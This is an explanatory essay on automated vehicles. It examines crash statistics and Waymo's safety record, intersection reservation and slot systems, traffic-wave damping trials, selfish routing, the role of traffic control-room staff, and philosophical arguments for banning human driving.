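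### Does human error cause 94 percent of crashes?

In a federal survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators assigned the "critical reason" for the crash to a driver in 94 percent of cases. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events that led to a crash, and the regulator warned in its 2015 summary that it should not be read as the cause. Supporters of driverless cars nevertheless often claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, and some suggest that automation could prevent nearly all of them.

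Suppose a driver with worn tyres brakes slightly late on an unlit bend and slides off the road. The crash is attributed to the driver because the late braking was the last failure, but better tyres, a street light or a lower speed limit might each also have prevented it.

Removing the driver removes only some of the errors that cause crashes. In 2020 the IIHS studied crashes from the same survey and estimated that automated cars would prevent about a third of them if their only advantages over human drivers were seeing better and never being drunk or asleep. Most of the others involved choices, such as driving too fast for the road. Automated cars would prevent those crashes too, but only if their designers put safety ahead of speed. Software can also introduce new errors, as in the Tempe crash.

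Waymo's record is a better test than the survey because it shows what happened when one of the vehicles in traffic had no human driver. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo's latest data include 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with the 72 it would expect from human drivers. Automation therefore seems to remove most of the errors of the driver it replaces, but not those of other people on the road.

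Some of those errors leave a car no way to avoid a crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) gives the example of an automated car waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side and a distracted lorry driver approaching from behind.

### Harm that crash rates leave out

These statistics don't include incidents in which a Waymo passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, blocks an ambulance, or drives into a flooded street and strands its passenger. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car is touched, so the statistics would also leave out a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a stalled robotaxi.

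Recalls and investigations fill part of this gap. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses, yet the Austin case, in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, happened the following month. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous fault that its owner should fix. However, the number of recalls is a bad way to compare safety, because one recall can cover a whole fleet and a company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls.

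Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from carrying fewer people who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody on board. Four fifths of those crashes injured no one, compared with just over half of the crashes with passengers. Having fewer people on board can't explain most of the advantage, because airbags also deploy in empty cars and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

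The risk of each trip also includes the miles driven without a passenger. If close to half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, as they are in California, the 68 percent reduction per mile would shrink to about 36 percent per mile with a passenger. This adjustment is fair only when comparing Waymo with people driving their own cars, because human ride-hail drivers also travel empty between customers.

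### How safe is safe enough?

A driverless car can be safer than the average human driver and still be less safe than a sober, attentive one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. If sober, attentive drivers had 0.3 times the average risk per mile and accounted for 90 percent of the miles, the other drivers would have 7.3 times the average risk.

If the average driver's crash risk is set at 1, an automated system with a risk of 0.2 would be 80 percent safer than the average driver but only a third safer than an attentive driver with a risk of 0.3. A very careful driver with a risk of 0.15 would be a third more likely to crash after switching to it.

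| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | A system with a risk of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 1 | Passes easily |
| Safer than a sober, attentive driver | 0.3 | Passes |
| Ten times safer than the average driver | 0.1 | Fails |
| No worse than human drivers in any condition | Varies with the condition | The average can't settle it |

The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how adding robotaxis to current traffic would change the number of crashes, but it is less useful for deciding how well a car ought to drive. Waymo accepted this in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst as too easy and aimed for a driver who is behaving safely, much as China's new standard does.

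Nobody can calculate the crash rate of attentive drivers. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but no one records how many miles people drive sober and watching the road. Waymo therefore uses simulated conflicts to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. The 0.3 in the example is invented because we lack that crash rate, and we don't know whether Waymo's real advantage over careful drivers is large or small.

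Germany's rules on approving automated vehicles show how hard it is to write such a standard into law. In several places they require operation free of hazards, which no vehicle can achieve, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Elsewhere they require evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, which a company could provide.

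Requiring driverless cars to be ten times safer than human drivers before release leaves room for error. If the human benchmark is wrong by a factor of two, or the software does worse in the next city, a system with a tenth of the average risk is still safer than people. But waiting for that margin leaves more of the driving to humans in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That result depends on the early cars staying in service. A single pedestrian crash ended Cruise's driverless service, so a company that releases its cars too soon may delay the benefits.

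The last standard in the table reveals a problem that the others miss. Suppose that human drivers have a risk of 1 in all weather, and that the automated system has a risk of 0.1 in the dry but 1.1 in heavy rain, which falls on a tenth of its miles. Its average risk is 0.2, but everyone who rides in heavy rain would be slightly safer with a human driver. The operator can remove this risk by suspending the service when it rains hard, which also lowers the average to 0.1. For real fleets, it is difficult to get enough miles in each condition to measure the risk. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and its safety comparison leaves out freeways, so we can't tell from its record how its cars would do on an icy motorway.

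## Traffic signals and coordinated traffic, with and without human drivers

Engineers hope that automated cars could shorten waits at red lights and in traffic jams by coordinating with one another and with the junctions they cross. This could be a reason besides safety to ban human driving, but only if human drivers prevent these gains. Some of the proposed gains would need nearly every car to be automated, while others would need only about one car in twenty, or just better use of existing lanes and signals.

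### Booking space in a junction

A green light usually gives one direction of traffic far more of the junction than its cars are using at any moment. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed replacing the light with a computer that lets each car book the space it will occupy at each moment. The computer, called an intersection manager, divides the junction into a grid of small tiles. Dresner and Stone used a 24 by 24 grid for a junction with three lanes in each direction.

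Suppose that car A is heading north and car B is heading west. Both are 200 metres from the junction and driving at 90 km/h, so each would arrive in eight seconds.

1. A sends a request with its size, speed, lane and arrival time. The manager simulates A's path, finds every tile free and reserves each one for the time when A will be on it.
2. B's request arrives a moment later. The simulation shows B on one of A's tiles while A is still there, so the manager rejects the request.
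3. B slows down slightly. The manager ignores further requests from B for half a second, which stops rejected cars from flooding it with messages.
4. B then requests a crossing 0.7 seconds later than its original one. A will have left the tile by then, and the manager confirms the booking.

B covers the 200 metres in 8.7 seconds, at an average of 83 km/h, and never stops. Without a booking, it would have had to wait at the edge of the junction.

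A goes first only because its request arrived first. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that this first-come rule needs very little information. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses junctions that instead auction the bookings, so B could go first if its passenger was in a hurry and willing to pay.

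The design handles small failures sensibly. If a confirmation gets lost, the car has no booking and has to send another request, which delays it but doesn't cause a crash. The manager also reserves extra space in front of and behind each car in case it arrives slightly early or late. Dresner and Stone put a separate manager at each junction partly because one computer running a whole city's traffic would be a very sensitive point of failure. Such a computer would be vulnerable to the kind of common-cause failure that stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan.

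In simulations of the reservation system with only automated cars, the average delay was never more than a second longer than if the cars could pass through one another. In an earlier version with one lane in each direction, ordinary lights could no longer handle the flow at the heaviest traffic tested, while the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. But the simulated cars never skid, and they cross the junction at up to 90 km/h, which few cities would allow.

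### Why the order of crossing matters

Comparing car-by-car booking with ordinary traffic lights is also a little unfair, because automated cars could make traffic lights work better too. *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two systems using the same cars. Under the signal system, the cars adjusted their speed to reach the junction on green, so they didn't lose time starting from a standstill. Car-by-car booking caused almost no delay in light traffic but very long queues in heavy traffic. Signals had an even greater advantage when the cars' technology was less mature.

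The likely reason is that two cars on crossing paths need a bigger gap between them than two cars following each other. Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, worked out the consequences mathematically for two single-lane roads that cross. In their model, each car gets a time slot and adjusts its speed to arrive on time. Let *T*₁ be the time the junction needs for a car when the next one comes from the same road, and *T*₂ the longer time it needs when the next one comes from the other road. If the roads take turns and *n* cars cross in each turn:

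**Cars per second = *n* ÷ ((*n* − 1) × *T*₁ + *T*₂)**

In Tachet and colleagues' example, *T*₂ is about 1.47 seconds longer than *T*₁. The table uses one second for *T*₁, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Order of crossing | Cars per hour, both roads together |
|---|---|
| One car from each road in turn | 1,460 |
| Five cars from each road in turn | 2,780 |
| Twenty cars from each road in turn | 3,350 |
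| A single road with no crossing traffic | 3,600 |

Letting cars cross in groups more than doubles the capacity in this example. Traffic lights also group cars, but they lose five to eight seconds at each change. A slot system loses only about a fifth of that, so it can switch between the roads much more often.

Tachet and colleagues found that a slot system that groups cars could carry up to twice as much traffic as a light with a fixed cycle. The same system with a first-come rule could carry only slightly more than the light. Both slot systems greatly reduced the average delay:

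| Cars arriving per hour | Fixed traffic light | Slots, first come | Slots, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 5.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 1,440 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 1,764 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

The slot systems look especially good in the last row because the light is close to its limit, where delays grow very quickly. A light that adapted to the traffic might do better than this one. In a separate simulation, *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* found that a slot-based junction also reached a limit, at 650 to 750 vehicles per hour in each lane.

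*Rhythmic Control of Automated Traffic* (2020) also found that the first-come rule had the lowest capacity of the three systems it tested. Its own system, in which cars cross at regularly repeating times, handled the most traffic unless demand from the different directions was very uneven. In that case ordinary signals could handle more.

These results count against the first-come rule, not against reservations in general. As *Blue Phase* (2018) points out, a reservation system can copy a traffic light, so it should do at least as well as one if it lets vehicles through in the best order. But it may not be able to find that order in the second or two available, and it may add much less capacity over a well-run signal than the early simulations suggested.

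### Junctions that human drivers can use

Human drivers can't time their arrival precisely enough to use a tile of the intersection booked for 0.36 seconds, so Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights for them. Human drivers cross on green as usual, while an automated car can cross on red if it gets a booking. The intersection manager has no data on where the human drivers are, so it treats every path open to them as occupied.

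This caution makes the system safe but removes most of its benefit. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, report that the system improves little or not at all on ordinary signals when fewer than 90 percent of cars are automated. Most of the small gain below that level comes from automated cars turning right on red, which human drivers in the United States are generally allowed to do already.

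Sharon and Stone's protocol, H-AIM, adds sensors that count the cars in each lane. If a sensor detects three cars in a lane but only two have requested a booking, the manager treats the third as human-driven and keeps that lane's paths clear. If all three have requested one, it can release the unused paths to other automated cars. A car with a broken radio also counts as human-driven, which wastes some space but is safe. However, human drivers can't be allowed to change lanes near the junction, because the manager might then treat an occupied path as free.

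In simulation, H-AIM reduced delays for automated cars even when they made up 1 percent of traffic. It didn't noticeably reduce overall congestion until their share passed 10 percent.

Sharon and Stone's results also show how much a city could gain without any automated cars. They simulated a four-way junction with three lanes on each approach and 600 vehicles arriving per hour in each lane. With ordinary signals and one permitted direction per lane, 4,989 vehicles got through in an hour. Making half the cars automated increased this by about 8 percent, to 5,367. Without automated cars, letting some lanes serve more than one direction increased the original figure by 25 percent, to 6,242, with every car still obeying the signals. The one-direction rule had forced the 60 percent of drivers going straight into a single lane.

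The same figures show that favouring automated cars can reduce traffic flow. To encourage people to switch to them, Sharon and Stone suggest restricting the turns that human drivers can make from each lane while letting automated cars turn from any lane. When a tenth of the cars were automated, 5,075 vehicles got through the junction under this scheme, about a fifth fewer than the 6,309 that did when all cars had the more flexible lanes.

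Other proposals differ on how many cars must be automated. *Efficient Intersection Control for Minimally Guided Vehicles* (2017) claims that its scheme could carry more traffic than a signal even if humans drove 70 percent of the cars. The signal in its example handled only about 600 vehicles an hour, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the signal was designed. *Blue Phase* proposes alternating ordinary green phases with phases reserved for automated cars. *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* (2018) describes a scheme in which a person drives most of the trip and the car takes over only to cross the junction, which would allow precise timing without ending human driving.

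| Scheme | Share of cars that are automated | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Dresner and Stone's reservations with signals | Over 90% | Much shorter average delay |
| H-AIM | 1% | Shorter delay for automated cars |
| H-AIM | Over 10% | Less congestion overall |
| Minimally guided vehicles | 30% | More capacity than one example of a signal |

All these results come from simulations. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, complain that research on automated junctions typically leaves out human drivers, uses simplistic simulations, or makes no use of the traffic systems cities already have. In *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (2022), they extended H-AIM to signals that change their timing in response to traffic. With these signals, the exact time a light will turn green is uncertain, so the intersection manager has to calculate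 safe limits on when that could happen.

### One car that smooths the traffic

Motorway traffic can stop for no visible reason. One driver slows slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a few cars back somebody has to stop. The jam then moves backwards along the road as drivers leave at the front and join at the rear. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave and have tested a remedy with real cars.

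In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car in front and catch up if a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every run, although the ring had no junctions, hills or lane changes. The researchers then changed how one car controlled its speed. A person steered that car throughout, even when its speed was automated.

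The idea was to drive at the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead speeds off, the controlled car lets a gap open, and when the car ahead brakes, the gap absorbs the difference. The cars behind then have less reason to brake. The controller in the first run held a chosen speed if the gap was large enough, slowed as the gap shrank, and stopped if it became too small. It set each limit with this formula:

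**Gap limit = minimum gap + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

The stopping limit used a minimum gap of 4.5 metres and a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared. The limit was 4.5 metres if the controlled car was not gaining on the one ahead, and rose to 7.5 metres if the car was gaining at 3 metres per second.

Stern and colleagues tried three versions. The table compares the period when the wave was present with the best period under control.

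| Who controlled the speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed from an observer | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained human, with a target speed from an observer | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that worked out the average speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

A trained human driver could therefore damp the wave too, though not as well as the best software. He had practised extensively, and an observer told him the right speed. Ordinary drivers would have neither advantage, but a phone or a roadside sign could tell them the speed, and they would mostly need to learn not to close every gap.

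The evidence on fuel and braking is stronger than the evidence on traffic flow. In the first run, slightly more cars passed per hour just after the researchers switched the software off than during the software's best period, so the software may not have caused all of the increase. The result also depended on the target speed. At 7.5 metres per second the wave almost disappeared, but at 8 metres per second the controlled car was faster than the traffic around it and the wave came back.

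The ring also made the task easier than on a real road, because nobody could change lanes. On a motorway, other drivers may move into the gap that the controlled car leaves. The instruction to close gaps may also have produced stronger waves than usual. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the ring as a confined setting for these waves and discusses it alongside a later test on an open motorway.

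### The 100-car trial in Tennessee

CIRCLES, an American research consortium, ran that test. It used 100 Nissan Rogues with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). The cars drove among ordinary traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains that the project automated their speed with a system called the MegaController. Roadside equipment could monitor every vehicle on the instrumented stretch, including those outside the trial.

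Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed the traffic around one of the controlled cars, which was driving in one of the motorway's four lanes. They report that the car reduced both the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. This matters because drivers on I-24 could change lanes and fill gaps, which the drivers on the ring could not. But the result comes from a single car, and some waves on a real motorway fade by themselves. Researchers would need many such passes, with the controller on and off in similar traffic, to measure its usual effect.

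Temple University said a single equipped car in the trial could influence up to 20 cars around it, but it said this when the consortium still had months of data to analyse. Making motorway traffic at least 10 percent more energy-efficient was a goal of CIRCLES, not a finding.

Energy savings are hard to measure on an open road because researchers can't put a fuel meter in every passing car. They can record how each vehicle speeds up and slows down and use a model to estimate its energy use. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes a check of the project's models against a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place at various speeds. An error of a few percent in a model could hide or exaggerate much of a 10 percent saving. The error mostly cancels out if it is the same proportion in smooth traffic and in waves,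 but not if it is larger during hard acceleration, which the controlled cars are supposed to prevent.

Wave damping gives little support to a ban on human driving, because it may work with only about one controlled car in twenty, and those cars can have human drivers. Under a ban, traffic waves could still persist if automated cars closed every gap, as human drivers tend to do.

### What selfish routing costs

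Drivers can also lose time by choosing the wrong roads. Even when each driver picks the fastest route available, everyone may end up worse off. The British economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920, and a modern version of it is easy to calculate.

Two roads connect a suburb to a city. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. The short road is never slower than the long one, so every driver chooses it, and every trip takes 60 minutes.

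Suppose instead that a central system sends a share *x* of the drivers down the short road. Measured in hours, the average trip takes:

***x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1**

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when *x* is one half. When drivers choose selfishly, the average is 60 minutes, which is 4/3 times as long.

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any road network, however complicated, if each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic. A short version of the argument goes as follows. Let *t*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* be the travel time on a road with traffic *x*, where *a* and *b* are not negative. Let *f* be the traffic on that road when drivers choose selfishly, and *g* the traffic in the best arrangement. Each driver is already on a fastest route, so moving people to the best arrangement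 could not lower the total if travel times stayed fixed at their selfish level. Added up over all roads:

**Σ *f* × *t*(*f*) ≤ Σ *g* × *t*(*f*)**

The travel times do change when traffic moves. On each road, using *t*(*f*) instead of *t*(*g*) overstates the cost of the best arrangement by *a* × *g* × (*f* − *g*). This product is largest when *g* is half of *f*, so it is at most *af*² ÷ 4, which is no more than a quarter of *f* × *t*(*f*). If *S* is the total selfish travel time and *B* the best possible total:

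***S* ≤ *B* + *S* ÷ 4, so *S* ≤ (4 ÷ 3) × *B***

Selfish routing can waste more time on real roads, where delays rise much more steeply than in a straight line as traffic grows. If the short road's travel time rose with the fourth power of its traffic, selfish routing would take about 2.15 times as long as the best arrangement. But when travel time does rise in a straight line with traffic, selfish routing takes at most 4/3 as long, and in many networks drivers lose much less.

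Central routing gives the drivers it sends the long way a reason to disobey. In the best arrangement, half the drivers take 60 minutes and the other half take 30. Nobody is worse off than before, but anyone on the long road could save almost half an hour by switching to the short one. A city could make people take turns, so that each averages 45 minutes, or charge a toll on the short road equal to what drivers would pay to save 30 minutes.

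Neither method requires a driverless car, because a human driver can follow directions from an app or pay a toll. Automation makes the directions easier to enforce, since a passenger without a steering wheel can't turn onto the shorter road. It doesn't make them any fairer, and a company that routed its fleet for the good of the city would give its passengers slower service.

The next table shows this problem in the two-road example. The drivers who follow central routing all take the long road, and the others choose for themselves.

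| Share following central routing | Their trip | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 min | 60 min |
| 20% | 60 min | 48 min | 50 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

A small share of cooperative cars helps traffic, but all the benefit goes to people whose cars don't cooperate. A robotaxi company would have little reason to offer cooperative driving unless the city paid for it or required its competitors to do the same.

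### Pedestrians, cyclists and extra traffic

Pedestrians can't send reservation requests as cars do. Dresner and Stone suggest push-button signals for them and for cyclists, which would work but take up a lot of the junction's time. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 17.5 seconds to cross a road with three lanes in each direction, which is about 21 metres wide, whereas a slot system loses 1.47 seconds when it switches between roads. If someone presses the button once a minute, cars lose the use of that crossing for nearly 30 percent of the time.

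The junction could let cars on other paths keep moving while people cross, but traffic lights already do much the same. The more often people cross, the more the junction has to work in phases, and the less it gains from booking each car separately. Tachet and colleagues' doubling of capacity is for two streams of cars, so it applies better to a junction between two main roads on the edge of a city than to one outside a railway station.

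Cyclists are harder to fit in because they share lanes with cars but move at different speeds. H-AIM might count a cyclist as a human driver and keep the lane's paths clear if the sensor detects the bicycle. If the sensor misses it, the number of detected vehicles matches the number of requests, and the manager could give the cyclist's path to a car. A bicycle could carry a transmitter, but saving a few seconds would not justify a junction that was safe only for people with transmitters.

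Shorter delays also tend to attract more traffic. People who can sleep or work on the way may accept a longer commute, and some bus passengers may switch to cars. In Tachet and colleagues' table, a junction with grouped slots has a shorter delay at 1,764 cars an hour than a traffic light has at 1,440, so it could handle over a fifth more traffic and still be faster. But the extra cars would add to traffic at the next junction, bridge or car park.

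Empty cars could use up much more of the gain. If all cars ran empty as often as Waymo's do in California, the same trips would need almost twice as many car miles, and a junction with double the capacity would be nearly as full as before. Private cars might run empty less often, or more often if their owners sent them home to avoid paying for parking. Better coordination therefore can't guarantee quicker trips unless something also limits the amount of traffic.

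### Who controls traffic lights today

People already leave most second-by-second decisions about traffic lights to machines. In the simplest systems, engineers count the traffic and write a fixed plan for each part of the day. The plan for the morning peak might give the main road 50 seconds of green and the side road 25. It runs unchanged even if a school holiday empties the side road, and it works less well as traffic patterns change.

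Adaptive systems adjust signal timings as traffic arrives. SCATS, which Sydney's road authority introduced in the early 1970s, sets signals using vehicle counts from wire loops in the road surface. It now runs many junctions in Tehran, where it recorded more than 1.3 billion vehicle counts in six months, according to *Hourly Origin–Destination Matrix Estimation Using Intelligent Transportation Systems Data and Deep Learning*. SCOOT, a British system, makes frequent small changes to the length of each green, the length of the whole cycle, and the interval between greens at successive junctions.

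Nobody approves each change to the signal timing. Engineers set limits, such as the longest cycle and the shortest time a pedestrian gets to cross, and the system works within them. In the terms used for vehicles, humans are on the loop. Cities have accepted this for decades, so a proposal to take people out of traffic management has to concern something other than how long each light stays green.

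Some newer tools bring people back into slower decisions. Google's Green Light, for example, uses traffic data to suggest better signal timings for a junction, and the city's engineers decide whether to apply them. The tool suits cities whose signals run on fixed plans, because it needs no new detectors in the road and engineers have days to consider each suggestion.

Researchers are also developing controllers that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The software tries different signal changes, usually in a simulation, and receives a higher score when, for instance, fewer cars are waiting. Over many attempts, it learns which changes score best. *Adaptive urban traffic signal control based on enhanced deep reinforcement learning* applies the method to a single four-way junction with three lanes on each approach and four signal phases.

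Signals are easier to control at a single junction than across a city. A controller scored on its own queue could improve its score by sending cars faster into a junction that is already full, which would make traffic worse. The score also determines whose time matters. If it counts waiting vehicles, a bus with 60 passengers counts the same as an empty robotaxi, and a person waiting to cross doesn't count at all. Learned controllers mostly move human judgement from the signals to the choice of score, where residents are less likely to notice it.

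### What control-room staff do

Traffic control room staff matter most when something happens that the detectors can't identify. Suppose a lorry overturns just beyond a junction. The wire loops register a long queue, and an adaptive system may respond with a longer green light, which sends more cars towards the blocked road. An operator can see the lorry on camera, hold traffic back at earlier junctions, put a diversion on the roadside signs and tell the police which approach is still clear.

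Planned events are easier because staff can load a prepared plan when a stadium is about to empty and adjust it if the match goes to extra time. Software could do much of this work if someone gave it the schedule. Telephone calls with the stadium, the police and the bus company would be harder to automate, because each organization may know something that no traffic sensor can detect.

During a wildfire evacuation, staff may lengthen green lights on roads out of town, turn inbound lanes into outbound ones, and keep one route open for fire engines coming the other way. They may also have to decide which neighbourhood leaves first. A control system can carry out these decisions quickly, but somebody has to weigh one street's danger against another's and answer for the choice.

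When an ambulance approaches, Dresner and Stone's intersection manager grants bookings only to cars in lanes that contain an emergency vehicle. This clears the cars in front of the ambulance and works well when there is only one. But if a steady stream of fire engines arrived on one road during an evacuation, residents leaving on the other roads would get no bookings, so an operator would need the authority to suspend the rule.

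Control-room staff can't retime a traffic signal that has no power. A junction that uses bookings instead of lights would also stop working in a power cut, because its intersection manager couldn't confirm bookings, and cars may not enter without confirmation. Cities would need a fallback that works without the manager, such as a four-way stop, and police officers who can direct automated cars by hand.

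### Should engineers approve each change?

Human approval is easier to justify when a decision isn't urgent. During San Francisco's power cut, waiting for approval caused problems for Waymo cars that needed an answer at once. A new timing plan for a junction can wait a week, so the delay matters much less.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a tool proposes 100 timing changes across a city. Ninety-five would each save drivers a total of 10 hours of waiting a day, and the other five would each add 100 hours a day. Engineers take ten days to review the proposals and stop four of the five bad ones. The table shows the hours saved over a year.

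| | Applied at once | Applied after review |
|---|---|---|
| The city reverses any bad change after a day | 346,000 | 337,000 |
| Nobody notices the bad changes | 164,000 | 302,000 |

Having engineers review each change is very valuable if nobody measures the results, even though the engineers miss one bad change in five. But review takes more time than it saves if the city measures the results and reverses its mistakes. A city that wants to stop approving each change should therefore first make sure that it can detect a bad one.

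To test this with real signals, a city could randomly assign similar junctions to the two methods and compare them for a year. It would have to measure more than the delay to cars, because wire loops in the road would quickly detect a doubled queue on a main road but not a doubled wait for pedestrians crossing outside a hospital.

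## The argument for prohibiting human driving

Supporters of a ban on human driving mostly argue from safety. In their view, someone who could travel in a much safer self-driving car has no right to endanger other people by driving. Better-coordinated traffic is a weak reason for a ban, because cities can have much of it while people still drive.

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Travelling in an automated vehicle imposes much less risk of death and injury on other people than driving does.
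2. People may not impose a serious, avoidable risk on others when they have an acceptable substitute.
3. Automated vehicles are an acceptable substitute that people can obtain and afford.
4. A legal ban is a proportionate way to remove the risk.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit human driving on ordinary public roads.

Without the premise about proportionality, the argument would show only that driving is wrong, and many wrongs are legal, such as breaking a promise to a friend. The philosophers who defend versions of this argument are writing about a future in which its premises hold, and they don't claim that this future has arrived.

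### The philosophers' proposals

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that companies should not sell driverless cars while human drivers are safer, but that human driving should become illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. A person who took the wheel would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard think people have some right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. They cite public support for laws against drunk driving and passive smoking as evidence that people resent risks that aren't needed for travel.

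They doubt, however, that any government could ban driving outright, because owners keep their cars for about a decade and some owners are attached to them. They expect a law requiring new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option, or a law against manually driving a car that can drive itself. Lawsuits could add to the pressure. An injured pedestrian might sue a driver for driving manually when the car's software was safer, or sue the manufacturer for including a steering wheel.

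Bhargava and Berkey (2024) give a fuller version of the argument in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that if automated cars are as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and as reliably, and impose less risk on others, then human driving is wrong for the same reason that drunk driving is wrong. In their view, governments could then ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, a policy they defend by comparing it to compulsory vaccination.

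Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, would ban human-driven cars from "regular traffic" once automated cars are significantly safer. They expect resistance from car enthusiasts, so they also propose a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving. Bhargava and Berkey would also let enthusiasts drive on private roads and racetracks, and suggest that an automated vehicle could carry the old car there on a trailer. A 2019 article in The Conversation proposed designated places for hobby drivers. It compared driving with smoking, which many people enjoy but governments ban in public places to protect everyone else.

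### How much safer must automated cars be?

The premise about risk looks true for Waymo's robotaxis in a few American cities. They injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers would in the same places. Counting the miles the cars drive empty would narrow this advantage but not remove it. We know much less about other companies' cars, or about any driverless car on an icy motorway. Still, Waymo's record is better evidence for the premise than the claim, cited by Bhargava and Berkey, that human error causes at least 90 percent of crashes.

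Supporters of a ban disagree about how large the safety advantage has to be. The law professor Michael Dorf, writing in Verdict in 2016, asked whether automated cars would have to be ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer to justify a ban, and didn't settle on a number. Bhargava and Berkey set a much lower threshold. They think even a 5 or 10 percent greater risk of death or serious injury counts as significant when drivers impose it on a large population.

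### Do careful drivers have a claim to exemption?

A few people may drive better than the software. The premise about risk would be false for them, because they would endanger others more by letting it drive.

Bhargava and Berkey's own principle seems to exempt anyone who would be in more danger as a passenger in an automated car than as a driver. They say it rules out driving only if automated cars are safer for the people inside them as well as for others on the road.

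Sparrow and Howard point out that an automated car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because young or reckless drivers cause a large share of deaths. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total consequences, would introduce the cars as soon as they reduced deaths overall. A Kantian, who puts more weight on what we owe each individual, might wait until they were safer than most drivers or even the best driver. Sparrow and Howard think the software would surpass the best driver soon after it surpassed the average one, so the disagreement wouldn't last long. They may be right, but the improvement from average to best is "a matter of degree" only if engineers already know how to fix the kinds of errors that remain.

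Identifying the best drivers is harder. American police record about 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles driven. At that rate, an average driver who covers 100,000 miles in ten years has a 72 percent chance of a clean record, and a driver with half the average risk has an 85 percent chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of exceptional care. A driving test wouldn't reliably identify the best drivers either, because someone who drives superbly for an examiner may still drive while exhausted at other times.

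Road law already restricts some good drivers. Someone who drives well when slightly over the alcohol limit still breaks the law. A careful driver has a real claim to be exempt from a ban on human driving, but a government could reasonably reject it if checking each claim was impractical and the driver would lose little. If the ban would take away someone's livelihood, the government would need a better reason.

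### Is a sober driver like a drunk one?

Comparing sober drivers with drunk drivers seems unfair at first, because a drunk driver has been careless, while a sober driver may be rested, attentive and within the speed limit.

Bhargava and Berkey reply that drunk driving is wrong because it imposes extra risk on others that the driver could avoid without much expense or inconvenience, by arranging a lift or waiting until sober. If an automated car is available at a similar price, a sober driver can avoid the extra risk of driving even more easily. They also see no reason why an unnecessary risk should matter less when it comes from using a car as its makers intended, as a sober driver does, than when it comes from misusing one, as a drunk driver does.

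People can have a duty not to drive even if they would drive as well as they can. For example, a driver whose eyesight is failing through no fault of her own may concentrate harder than anyone else on the road, but she should still stop driving once she knows that she can't see pedestrians in time.

The analogy is weaker on the size of the risk. Suppose, as before, that a sober, attentive driver has 0.3 times the average risk, an impaired driver 7.3 times and an automated car 0.2 times. The sober driver poses 50 percent more risk than the automated car, far above Bhargava and Berkey's threshold. But that difference is only 0.1 times the average risk, while getting drunk adds 7 times the average risk, or 70 times as much.

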